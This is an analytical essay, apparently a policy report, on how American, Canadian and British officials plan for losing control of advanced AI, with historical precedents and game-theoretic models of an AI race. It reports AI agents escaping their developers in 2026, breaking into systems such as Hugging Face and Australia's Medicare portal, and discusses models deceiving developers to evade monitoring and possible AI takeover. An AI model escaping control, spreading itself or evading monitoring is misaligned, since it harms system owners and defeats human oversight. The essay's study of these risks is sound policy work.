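Well before 2026, experts had advised American officials to prepare for loss of control. On 25 March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that has long advised the Pentagon, testified to the Senate's armed services subcommittee on cybersecurity. He opened his testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), by asking what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers.

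Mitre's five problems cover most of what national security officials might fear or hope for from AGI. A country might use it to gain a sudden "wonder weapon", such as one that disables an enemy's computer networks in a first strike. Wider military use could shift the balance of power, for example by making hidden forces easier to find. AGI might teach people without expertise to build dangerous weapons. It might also act independently enough to count as an actor in world affairs. The race to build it could itself make countries less secure, because rivals might feel driven to act before they fell behind.

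Only the problem of an independent AI is mainly about loss of control. Mitre's example was a system with advanced programming skills that could "break out of the box" and act across cyberspace. Sixteen months later, OpenAI disclosed a limited version of this. Mitre treated AGI as both a tool and a threat, advising the government to learn what the technology could do, look for military uses, including routes to a wonder weapon, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead.

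Canada went a step further the next day. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe five possible worlds in 2030 that the group discussed:

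- AI stops improving, but criminals and terrorists still misuse it.
- AI becomes more capable but stays below AGI, and people gradually hand over decisions to it.
- Two or more rivals have superintelligences that they can control, and might fight an extremely fast war.
- One actor has the only controllable superintelligence and could impose a global tyranny.
- At least one superintelligence is beyond anyone's control and threatens humanity's existence.

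The Canadian exercise considered uncontrollable superintelligence separately from the controllable kind, which official documents rarely do, and led to different advice for each. For an uncontrollable system, Cass-Beggs and da Mota proposed preventing anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. They did not propose a way to recover if such a system were built, presumably because there might not be one. Their summary does not necessarily reflect the views of the officials who attended, and a one-day discussion does not commit a government to anything, but the exercise is good evidence that some Canadian security officials had seriously considered uncontrollable superintelligence a year before Mythos.

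American exercises have dealt with more familiar problems. In June 2024, CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents, in which participants talked through their response to an imaginary cyber emergency. An unsigned Briefly article, *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, describes a 2022 White House exercise about rivalry with China, held under Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser. The article is thin evidence, but it says officials considered how an AI race might develop, from trade wars to real wars and possibly the arrival of AGI.

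### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has given the Pentagon a more formal duty to plan. The annual defence law passed in December 2025 required the defence secretary to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026 (U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025)). The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are to lead the committee, which includes senior officers from every service. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any in existence, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

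The committee's duty on threats is to analyse how foreign adversaries might use advanced AI, including AGI, and to propose defences against that use. Human control falls under a separate duty to plan the Pentagon's own adoption of AI. For that plan, the committee must consider how people could "override" a system by technical or other means, and how to keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical". Congress therefore treated rivals' AGI as a threat and American AGI as something to adopt carefully. The members could interpret "risk mitigation" to include an American system that resisted being overridden, but the law does not require them to.

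The committee may also struggle to do much. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months, so it might meet just three or four times before its report is due. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on it within 60 days and suggested a focus on competition with China. By 30 June there was no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, though the law did not require an announcement. Unless Congress extends it, the committee will expire at the end of 2027, before most of the practitioners in the 2026 survey expected AGI.

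The same law set up a separate team to assess the Pentagon's AI models. The team must write a standard assessment method by June 2027 and apply it to the department's major systems by January 2028. Congress excluded systems used only for research, development or testing, and those with fewer than 500 users a year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that these exclusions could leave out some of the most powerful systems. They would also leave out the military equivalent of the models that escaped in 2026, since those were still being tested.

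### Who could order a shutdown?

A government would need to take several steps if a model escaped from an American company, and different people have authority over each.

| Step | Who could take it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | NSA and other federal agencies | The developer has to volunteer |
| Report the escape | The developer, to California's emergency services office | The state's definition of an incident is narrow |
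| Investigate | The FBI | Its criminal investigations look for a human culprit |
| Order networks to take protective action | CISA | Its binding orders cover only civilian federal agencies |
| Shut the model down | The developer | It controls only its own computers and accounts |

California has gone further than the federal government in defining loss of control in law. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include events involving loss of control, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody, so it probably would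 not have met the first condition. New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report an incident, which is slow for an AI agent that can copy itself in minutes but much faster than the three months Australia waited.

No federal official in the table has clear authority to order a private data centre offline because an AI system has escaped. The president could try to use older powers. The Communications Act of 1934 lets him close or take over communications facilities during war or a threat of war, but lawyers disagree about how far this applies to the internet, and an escaped model is not obviously a threat of war. He also has broad emergency powers over the economy, but only for threats that come largely from abroad, which would not include an American model on American servers.

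In practice, a president would probably telephone the company's chief executive and the owners of the data centres. Most of them would probably cooperate, and the suspension of the Anthropic model suggests that officials can persuade companies. Voluntary cooperation would be less reliable if the evidence were ambiguous, the shutdown were very expensive or the servers belonged to dozens of firms. Practitioners in the 2026 survey complained that the government has no process for deciding how to act on a warning sign.

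The US government is also planning for AI incidents through its cyber agencies. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump called for CISA to revise its cyber incident manuals to cover AI systems. This could help a federal agency whose chatbot had been hacked. To deal with an escaped model, officials would also need to know how to recognise its copies, whom to ask for its weights and what evidence would justify cutting off an innocent customer.

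British ministers have a more general power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security and existing law is not enough, they can make temporary emergency regulations, including orders to requisition or destroy property. They could probably use this power to close a data centre. No government has ever used it, Parliament has to approve the regulations within seven days, and the regulations do not apply to servers in other countries. The Act also does not make anyone responsible for telling ministers that an AI system is out of control. The AI Security Institute has the best technical knowledge, but nobody has publicly given it that responsibility.

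### Did the incidents change how officials see the danger?

There is some evidence that incidents lead politicians to see uncontrolled AI as a danger in its own right. The kill-switch bill appeared two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the US–China incident channel, Andy Burnham's call for humans to keep control and Metreweli's warning about self-improving AI all came within five months of it. Klare lists "rogue behavior" by models, along with Mythos and the dispute with Anthropic, among the developments that made the Trump administration rethink its approach.

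The dates also count against this explanation. Some of the most direct official attention to uncontrolled AI came before the incidents, including the Canadian workshop in March 2025, California's law that September and Ken McCallum's speech in October. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 seven weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure, so it cannot have been a response to it. Earlier rogue behaviour may have influenced him, but the order is about hacking.

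Officials handled most of the response through existing cyber policy because it gave them something to do. The NSA and CISA already had staff, legal powers and relationships with companies, and a network owner sees much the same damage whether a criminal or a stray model broke in. The remedies also overlap, since an escaped model can't exploit a flaw that the Treasury's clearinghouse has repaired. But this work protects possible victims, and does little to make a laboratory contain its models or to help anyone retrieve an escaped copy.

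The absorption explanation fits American agencies best. They changed how they test models for hacking ability and how they share software fixes. Statements about loss of control came mainly from legislators and British leaders. Britain is a partial exception because its AI Security Institute was already studying both hacking and control and did not have to choose.

All the same, the incidents of 2026 were a weak test. The break-ins were apparently brief, and the known direct effects in Australia were minor, so cyber agencies could reasonably think their methods were enough. It would be harder to think so after they had tried and failed to contain an escape.

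## How did earlier dangers with no enemy behind them reach threat lists?

Infectious disease and climate change reached US threat lists after politicians asked about them and analysts found ways to connect them with unrest abroad. The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment has no heading for either, though it still has one for cyberattack, which usually has an enemy behind it. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up the United States' own biological weapons, partly because their effects might be uncontrollable. These four cases suggest what might get uncontrolled AI onto a threat list and how long it might stay there.

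### Words, routines and budgets

Political scientists disagree about whether leaders' words or agencies' habits do more to create an official threat. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde emphasised words in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which set out the theory of securitisation. They kept the traditional idea that security is about survival but applied it to economic, environmental, political and social life as well as military affairs (Critical Legal Thinking, *Key Concept*, 2025). They focused less on whether a danger was real than on how people came to treat it as a matter of life and death.

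In their account, somebody with authority, usually a political leader, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, such as a state, a people or an ecosystem. E-International Relations quotes them comparing this declaration to making a promise or naming a ship, because saying the words is itself an act. An audience then has to accept the claim, and this might be a parliament, the public or a few senior officials, depending on whose consent the leader needs. If the audience agrees, the leader can break normal rules, for example by spending money without the usual scrutiny or detaining people without trial. Without that agreement, the declaration is only a "securitizing move".

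Critics of the theory, including Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, put less weight on speeches. Croft's *European non traditional security theory* calls their approach "insecuritization theory". In their view, police officers, border guards and analysts create official threats through everyday work, such as building databases, scoring risks and renewing budgets. An agency might treat something as a threat for years before a minister calls it one, or keep ignoring it afterwards.

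In the early 1970s Graham Allison and Morton Halperin, who studied how Washington makes foreign policy, argued that officials judge a policy partly by how it would affect their own agency. Halperin thought each agency protects its budget, its independence and its "essence", meaning the work its leading officials think it should be doing. On this view, an agency would likely welcome a threat that brings money for work it already values, and resist one that takes staff away from that work.

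### Infectious disease, 1996–2000

In June 1996, President Bill Clinton issued a directive calling for a more focused policy on infectious disease. In January 2000, *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (Noah and Fidas, 2000) assessed the danger for the National Intelligence Council. Don Noah came from the Armed Forces Medical Intelligence Center, which already studied foreign diseases because they can put troops out of action. In the preface, the council's chairman called disease a "nontraditional threat" and wrote that the estimate responded to growing concern among senior American leaders. No single outbreak prompted it, although AIDS killed about 2.3 million people in 1998, more than three times as many as in 1993.

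Noah and Fidas described the effects of infectious diseases, since a virus has no intent to assess. They expected these diseases to endanger Americans at home, threaten forces overseas and make weak countries less stable. For the last point, they cited a study that found a strong correlation between infant mortality and political instability. Intelligence analysts could then write about how a disease changes the behavior of foreign states, much as they would about a drought or a coup.

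Noah and Fidas also looked 20 years ahead, far beyond the usual range of a threat assessment. They judged the most likely of their three scenarios to be that the threat would worsen for about a decade and then ease unevenly. They warned that "a deadly and highly infectious new disease" could overturn this forecast. Doctors saw the first known cases of COVID-19 in December 2019, a month before the 20 years were up.

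The Clinton administration also formally declared HIV/AIDS a national security threat. *The Global Infectious Disease Threat and Its Implications for the United States* (University of Pennsylvania African Studies Center, 2000) relays an April 2000 Washington Post report of the decision. This looks like a clear case of securitisation, and Balzacq, Léonard and colleagues include a chapter on it in their book about the theory. But part of the audience rejected the claim, including Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, who said he did not see AIDS as a national security threat. The largest American response came three years later, when President George W. Bush promised $15 billion to fight AIDS abroad and Congress passed it as an ordinary aid programme.

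The Globalist's *The Infectious Search for a New Villain* (2000) suggested that infectious disease was listed because American defence planners had been looking for a new enemy since the Soviet Union collapsed. Intelligence agencies had lost money and staff in the 1990s, which gave them a motive to exaggerate the threat. But Noah and Fidas wrote that the threat within the United States was "relatively modest" compared with that from noninfectious diseases, which they would have been unlikely to say if they were trying to inflate it. The political order and the existing group of medical specialists explain more.

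Two of the six signs of reclassification, statements by leaders and an entry on the threat list, came fairly quickly for disease. Money and an emergency plan came later, prompted by an outbreak. In November 2005, after bird flu had killed people in Asia, President Bush published a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. The agencies kept warning publicly about pandemics, but the United States was still short of masks and tests in early 2020.

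### Climate change, 2008–2026

Much of the pressure to assess climate change came from outside the agencies. In 2007 a panel of retired American generals and admirals called it a "threat multiplier" and recommended an intelligence estimate. Members of Congress also pressed for one. The National Intelligence Council completed a classified assessment the next year. The council's chairman, Thomas Fingar, presented the main findings to two House committees on 25 June 2008, in a statement titled *National Intelligence Assessment on the National Security Implications of Global Climate Change*.

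Fingar's analysts used much the same method as Noah and Fidas. According to Weisshaar's *Sparks Fly at Joint Hearing on National Intelligence Assessment* (2008), the analysts judged that climate change alone was unlikely to make any state fail before 2030 but would worsen poverty, social tension and weak government. AP's *Climate change linked to national security* (2008) quotes Fingar as saying the most significant effects on the United States would be indirect, through what happened in other countries.

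In September 2009 the CIA, under its director, Leon Panetta, announced a Center on Climate Change and National Security with its own staff. John Barrasso, a Republican senator from Wyoming, tried to stop it, arguing that the CIA's job was to gather foreign intelligence and that a climate centre would not prevent terrorist attacks. In a statement from his office, he asked whether someone watching satellite video of Afghanistan would now have to watch polar ice caps instead.

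Attempts to block the centre failed, but the CIA closed it in November 2012 and moved its work to an office that studied economic and energy matters. Snider (2012) reported in *Amid Budget Scrutiny, CIA Shutters Climate Center* that the centre had little support inside the agency after Panetta left in 2011. *CIA closes dedicated climate change unit* (2012) quoted a spokesman as saying that the mission and resources remained "essentially unchanged". The episode fits the bureaucratic explanation well. Panetta had the authority to create an office but not to make officers regard the climate as the CIA's proper work, and Barrasso's objection was close to Halperin's idea of an agency's essence.

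Climate change stayed on the threat list after the centre closed. Dan Coats, Director of National Intelligence in Donald Trump's first term, included it in his annual assessments (Axios, *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list*, 2025). In the 2019 edition, he warned that floods, droughts and rising seas were threatening infrastructure, health, and water and food supplies.

The US intelligence community's annual threat assessment dropped climate change in March 2025. The Independent reported that Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told senators she had focused on the most critical threats and that it was "a given" that intelligence agencies would be aware of the environment they worked in. Sikorsky (2026) writes in *US Intelligence Community's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment Ignores Climate Change* that Gabbard also gutted the National Intelligence Council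 office that covered the subject, and accused the office of pursuing a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities.

The 2026 edition does not mention climate change either. The U.S. Intelligence Community did write that extreme weather was likely to keep driving migration indirectly, especially from Central America. In the Arctic section, analysts wrote that shipping lanes were becoming more accessible but did not explain that the ice is melting. Migration was one of the administration's top concerns, so analysts could still connect the weather to the border even though they could not include a section on the climate.

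Climate change thus led to statements, an entry on the threat list and, for three years, a separate staff. It never led the armed forces to accept a limit that greatly reduced their capability, although they are among the world's largest users of oil. Some allies have continued the analysis. Germany published an intelligence assessment of climate risk in 2024, and Britain published one on nature and security in 2026.

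### Cyberattack, 2013

On 12 March 2013 James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that "our statement this year leads with cyber" (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Current and Projected National Security Threats to the United States*, 2013). Garamone (2013) wrote in *Clapper Places Cyber at Top of Transnational Threat List*, for the Pentagon's news service, that people would have laughed at the idea ten years earlier.

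Clapper's predecessor, Dennis Blair, opened the 2009 assessment with the global economic crisis, so a danger that no enemy intended has led the American threat list at least once. Blair's analysts were worried mainly about the unrest that the crisis could cause abroad, and the 2010 assessment opened with cyberattacks instead. East Idaho News' *Intel Heads Now Fear Cyber Attack More Than Terror* overlooks both assessments when it describes cyberattacks under Clapper as the first top concern other than extremism since September 2001.

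Events helped move cyberattack back to the top of the list. The committee's chairman, Dianne Feinstein, mentioned recent attacks that had overwhelmed the websites of American banks, and a report by the security company Mandiant that traced years of hacking and theft of business secrets to a unit of the Chinese army. Terrorism was also receding, as Feinstein noted, which made room for another threat to rank first.

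However, the agencies had been reorganising for years before Clapper's statement. In 2008 foreign spies got malicious software into the Pentagon's classified networks, and the following year the Pentagon ordered that Cyber Command be created. By the time Clapper testified, its commander, General Keith Alexander, was forming new teams. FCW's *Cyber threats top the list of military, intelligence concerns* (2013) reports that 13 of them would conduct offensive operations and 27 would help regional and other commands plan them. Here the critics of securitisation theory have the better argument, because staff, money and procedures came before the most prominent declaration.

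The agencies also had something to gain. Clapper began his testimony with automatic budget cuts that would take more than $4 billion, about 7%, from the national intelligence programme. He warned that they would harm work on cyberattacks and much else, and the committee's vice chairman promised to protect the agencies' resources. The thefts and the attacks on banks were real, so the agencies' interest does not mean officials exaggerated the danger. But it was much easier for the agencies to accept a threat that meant expanding the NSA's existing work than one that meant having the CIA study ice.

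Cyberattack eventually produced five of the six signs. The emergency plan became clearer in 2016, when President Barack Obama named the agencies that would lead the response to a major incident. Limits on the United States' own hacking were much weaker. The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, after it had spread to computers in many other countries and its makers could no longer recall every copy. It did little damage outside Iran, and the Pentagon went on to build its offensive cyber teams.

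In the same 2013 testimony, Clapper listed disease and climate change as security concerns. Thirteen years later neither had its own heading, but cyberattack did, and that section covered China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal gangs. An enemy that attacks every week gives analysts something new to report each year and a new administration little reason to remove the subject.

### Biological weapons, 1969

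The United States had worked on biological weapons for more than 25 years when Nixon took office. The review that ended the programme began at the Pentagon. In a 1969 memorandum listed in the U.S. Department of State's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird asked for an immediate study of chemical and biological weapons. Congress and the public had become uneasy about both, particularly after thousands of sheep died near an army nerve-agent test in Utah in 1968.

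On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up every method of biological warfare, keep only defensive research and dispose of its stocks. The decision followed a study of more than six months by defence officials, diplomats, scientists and intelligence officers. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and could cause global epidemics.

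According to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology, Nixon ended the programme just as it had finally succeeded. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep at least part of it. Ending it was therefore a real sacrifice, and Nixon gave loss of control as a reason.

The military usefulness of biological weapons also mattered, and the two considerations are hard to separate. A general can't rely on a weapon that depends on the wind, takes days to work and might infect his own troops. The United States also had a substitute in nuclear weapons. According to Nixon's speechwriter William Safire, the president said privately that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. American officials also had reason to discourage biological weapons because they could give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a nuclear scale.

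Nixon's treatment of related weapons makes the mixed motives clearer. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the secret order that put the policy into effect, kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. Chemical weapons are also horrible, but they do not reproduce, and the Pentagon thought it might need them. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Toxins do not spread from person to person, so fear of an uncontrollable epidemic cannot explain that decision. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits the decision to Matthew Meselson, a biologist who advised the government from outside.

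Nixon's order tasked the CIA with monitoring other countries' biological programmes, required a yearly review, and allowed research into offensive methods where defence depended on it. Nixon did not need a public campaign or a new entry on a threat list, because he could command the people who made the weapons. The sign that requires the greatest sacrifice from an agency, of the six, appeared almost immediately.

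A presidential order still did not guarantee obedience. In 1975 Senate investigators learned that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, years after Nixon ordered the government to destroy such stocks. Scholars who study routines would not be surprised that one laboratory failed to carry out the order.

### From germs and hackers to uncontrolled AI

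Analysts could write about uncontrolled AI the way Noah and Fidas wrote about disease. They would describe its effects on forces, allies and unstable states, set out several scenarios, and say which was most likely and what could prove that judgment wrong. However, they would have far less data. Noah and Fidas had death rates for each disease, and Fingar's team could draw on decades of climate research, but nobody has statistics on AI systems that permanently escaped human control.

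Disease and climate change got into US threat assessments largely as things that happen to foreign countries and then affect Americans. A Chinese laboratory losing control of a model would fit that pattern better than an American laboratory losing control of one, and would therefore be more likely to be included.

Congress or the president could start the process simply by asking for an intelligence estimate, as both did in the earlier cases. The analysts who answered would need specialists. The Pentagon already had a medical intelligence centre in 2000, but no American intelligence agency has a publicly known unit that studies loss of control of AI. In Britain, MI5's new centre could draw on the AI Security Institute.

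Keeping a danger on the threat list may be harder than getting it there. AI threats involving Chinese hackers or terrorists will probably stay on the American list whoever is in office, but the sentence about humans keeping control could be dropped, as the section on climate change was. If Congress wanted analysis of that danger to continue, requiring a regular estimate by law would probably be more effective than making speeches about it.

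Securitisation theory describes the current British position quite well. Ken McCallum and Blaise Metreweli have declared a danger, but they have not asked for exceptional measures and no audience has granted any. In the United States, the history of cyberattack is a better guide. Agencies there learned to treat foreign hacking as a threat and their own as a tool, which was possible because a hacker's target and employer are normally on different sides. They are now dividing AI in the same way, but that division doesn't work for a system that nobody controls.

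Biological weapons are the most encouraging precedent but also the least similar. Nixon could close the government's programme by order, whereas private companies build the frontier AI models. He also had nuclear weapons to fall back on, while American commanders see no substitute for AI and are putting it into everyday use. Officers could tell in advance that nobody can control where an epidemic spreads, which made germs less attractive as weapons from the start. An AI system might follow its orders well for years before it stopped, and until then its usefulness would give people a reason to trust it.

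## Would seeing the danger make states hold back?

A state that fears uncontrollable superintelligence may still build it, because it may fear a rival's superintelligence more. Some researchers nevertheless expect governments to turn against it out of self-interest. Applied to military and intelligence agencies, the argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within the period for which agencies plan.
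2. Its builders cannot assure anyone that they would control it.
3. Losing control would harm the builder's own state.
4. Agencies will see this in time.
5. They will therefore act to prevent it.

The last step is the weakest, but each of the others has serious critics too.

### How soon might it arrive?

Many forecasters brought their dates for superintelligence forward in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, thought AI systems might take over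 within six to twelve months and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Defence officials could read similar forecasts in their trade press, where Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as early as 2027.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, makes the best-known case against expecting superintelligence soon. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took decades to raise factories' output because owners had to reorganise their buildings and their work around electric motors. In their view, inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and persuading organisations to adopt it are separate stages, and adoption is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They also doubt that greater intelligence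 automatically brings greater power over the world.

Progress since then has weakened the idea that AI's abilities will grow slowly. Patel changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics, as he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). The point about slow adoption has held up better, but it is limited reassurance about loss of control, because an AI system that broke into computers to spread itself would not have to wait for anyone to adopt it.

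Many experts still expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. But even that is within the period defence ministries buy equipment for, since a warship ordered today should still be at sea in 2040. Analysts who write about threats in the coming year have more reason to leave superintelligence out.

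### Could its builders promise control?

Some people who want the United States to build superintelligence admit that they cannot promise to control it. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) outlined a plan for a government-backed effort to build it, yet wrote that there were reasons to believe nobody could control it "in any meaningful way".

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains how engineers might fail to control a superintelligence. They might specify the wrong goals, or the trained system might form a different version of the right ones. A capable system with slightly wrong goals could have reasons to seek power. Much of a superintelligence's military value would also come from its ability to act on its own. Commanders would want to use that ability, so they could not keep control by approving every action.

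In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume a 15% risk of catastrophe for a state that races. They based this partly on surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. They acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. These surveys are good evidence that experts cannot assure states that superintelligence would be controllable, but they don't reliably measure the size of the risk.

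Assurance may be too strict a standard, though. Governments license airliners and nuclear power stations that might fail, as long as failure seems unlikely enough and people can limit the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think similar precautions, such as restricting what an AI system can access and stopping it automatically when it misbehaves, could keep people in control of AI whose goals are imperfect. These precautions work best if progress is slow enough for engineers to learn from small failures. Katzke and Futerman expect progress to be too fast for that, because an AI system that gave one country a decisive lead would probably have improved very rapidly.

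### Would the builder's own state suffer?

People who favour a race usually assume that superintelligence could defeat any armed force. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, a superintelligence that escaped its makers could also defeat their own country's armed forces. If the assumption is false, there is much less reason to race.

Smaller accidents may mostly hurt people in other countries. In June 2026, for example, an agent from the American company OpenAI breached Australia's Medicare portal. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also notes that one country may be better than another at pushing the risks of unaligned AGI onto others.

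A government might also accept a risk of ruin to avoid a greater one. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance that building superintelligence would lead to a loss of control that threatens human survival. If it does not build, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate the United States. A government that considers domination as bad as loss of control would build, because 10% is less than 20%.

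Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect real officials to reason this way. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that leaders might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Harm to their own state is therefore a reason for caution, but leaders will weigh it against what they think a rival would do to them.

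### Would agencies see it in time?

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger of losing control of AI. They first cite a March 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 people asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety followed that October, and the Bletchley summit took place in November. In May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

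This evidence is out of date for the United States. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that June his administration removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name. Two of the seven authors also hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The warnings from Ken McCallum of MI5 and Blaise Metreweli of MI6 are more recent and come from the heads of intelligence services, so they are better evidence for this step, at least in Britain.

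Officials could also notice the danger too late because they know too little about what AI companies are doing. One former researcher told Harris and Harris, "The government doesn’t really know what’s going on in the labs". Harris and Harris add that China, which is free to spy on American companies, may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does. They wrote this before the companies agreed to the voluntary reviews of 2026, which should have helped somewhat.

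AI could advance too quickly for even well-informed agencies to respond. If Christiano's shortest forecast were right, AI systems might take over as early as May 2027, about two months after US intelligence agencies would normally publish that year's threat assessment.

### A race that neither side wants

Suppose, however, that agencies see the danger clearly and in time. A simple game shows why their governments might still race. Two states each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back, and each values the possible outcomes as follows:

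- If both hold back, each gets 0.
- If one wins a race, it gets +50 and the other gets −50.
- If they tie, each gets 0.
- If anyone loses control, both get −1,000.

The numbers are only illustrative. Suppose also that a single racer has a 10% risk of losing control. A state that races alone can then expect:

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −55

Holding back would have given it 0, so it should hold back if its rival does. If the rival races alone, the state that holds back can expect:

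0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −145

If the state joins the race instead, the two states tie unless one loses control. Its expected result is then −1,000 times the risk that one of them loses control, which is better than −145 if that risk is below 14.5%. The table shows one state's expected results if the risk with two racers is 12%.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −145 |
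| State races | −55 | −120 |

Katzke and Futerman call this kind of game a trust dilemma. Each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each state would do better by racing, no matter what its rival did.

Suppose secret studies in Washington and Beijing have both produced these figures. Both governments would prefer mutual restraint, but neither can read the other's study. Each can see the other's new data centres, which might be for chatbots or for superintelligence, and can hear the other's politicians talk about winning. On these figures, a state should race if it thinks there is more than about a 69% chance that its rival is racing. If both governments are that suspicious, both will race and can expect −120 instead of 0, even though both understand the danger.

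The lower the risk of catastrophe, the less a state has to suspect its rival before racing makes sense. If the risk were 5%, whether one state raced or both did, a 6% chance that the rival was racing would be enough to justify racing too. If the risk were below about 4.8%, racing alone would beat mutual restraint and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, shows that this threshold depends only on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning. These figures are for a catastrophe 20 times as bad as winning is good. If it were only nine times as bad, the threshold would be 10%.

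A higher risk could prevent the race. If two projects each had an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19%. Joining the race would then have a payoff of −190, and a state should hold back even if its rival raced. But leaders would have to believe that the combined risk was closer to 19% than 12%, and nobody can measure it that precisely.

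The RAND study finds a similar pattern when countries choose between developing AGI at a steady pace and accelerating at greater risk. Suppose being first is worth 100 more than being second, and accelerating alone would raise a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, for an expected gain of 30. If the harm each country expects from the added risk is more than 30, neither has a reason to accelerate while the other keeps to the steady pace. But in every version of the game that Abraham and colleagues studied, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Playing the game repeatedly can help, because each country can threaten to retaliate later, but only if it can detect cheating and AGI doesn't arrive before it can retaliate.

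Roussel and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because in their model a state that pauses to improve safety can still win. For two equally capable states that know fairly well what superintelligence requires and expect the winner to take everything, their formulas imply that both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they pause only if they trust each other. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state is ahead, the model also allows a less stable result in which the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it.

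They also find that states have more reason to race when they are surer that superintelligence is possible. The November 2026 forecasts may therefore have made restraint harder, even though they also gave agencies more reason to take the danger seriously.

All these models treat a state as a single rational player, but a real president has elections to win and may leave office before the worst consequences arrive.

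### What would each side need to see?

Katzke and Futerman think that states could check on each other well enough to avoid the race. A superintelligence project would probably need enormous data centres, which satellites can photograph. The checks would not have to be perfect, since neither state wants to cheat unless it thinks the other is cheating. The game above supports their view if leaders believe the risk is high. At a 12% joint risk, a state could seriously doubt that its rival was holding back and still do better by holding back itself, but at 5% it would need to be nearly certain of its rival's restraint.

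Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to confirm that a state is complying may also reveal how to attack it. For example, an inspector in a data centre might find out which AI systems the armed forces run there. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that could train a superintelligence away from those the armed forces use.

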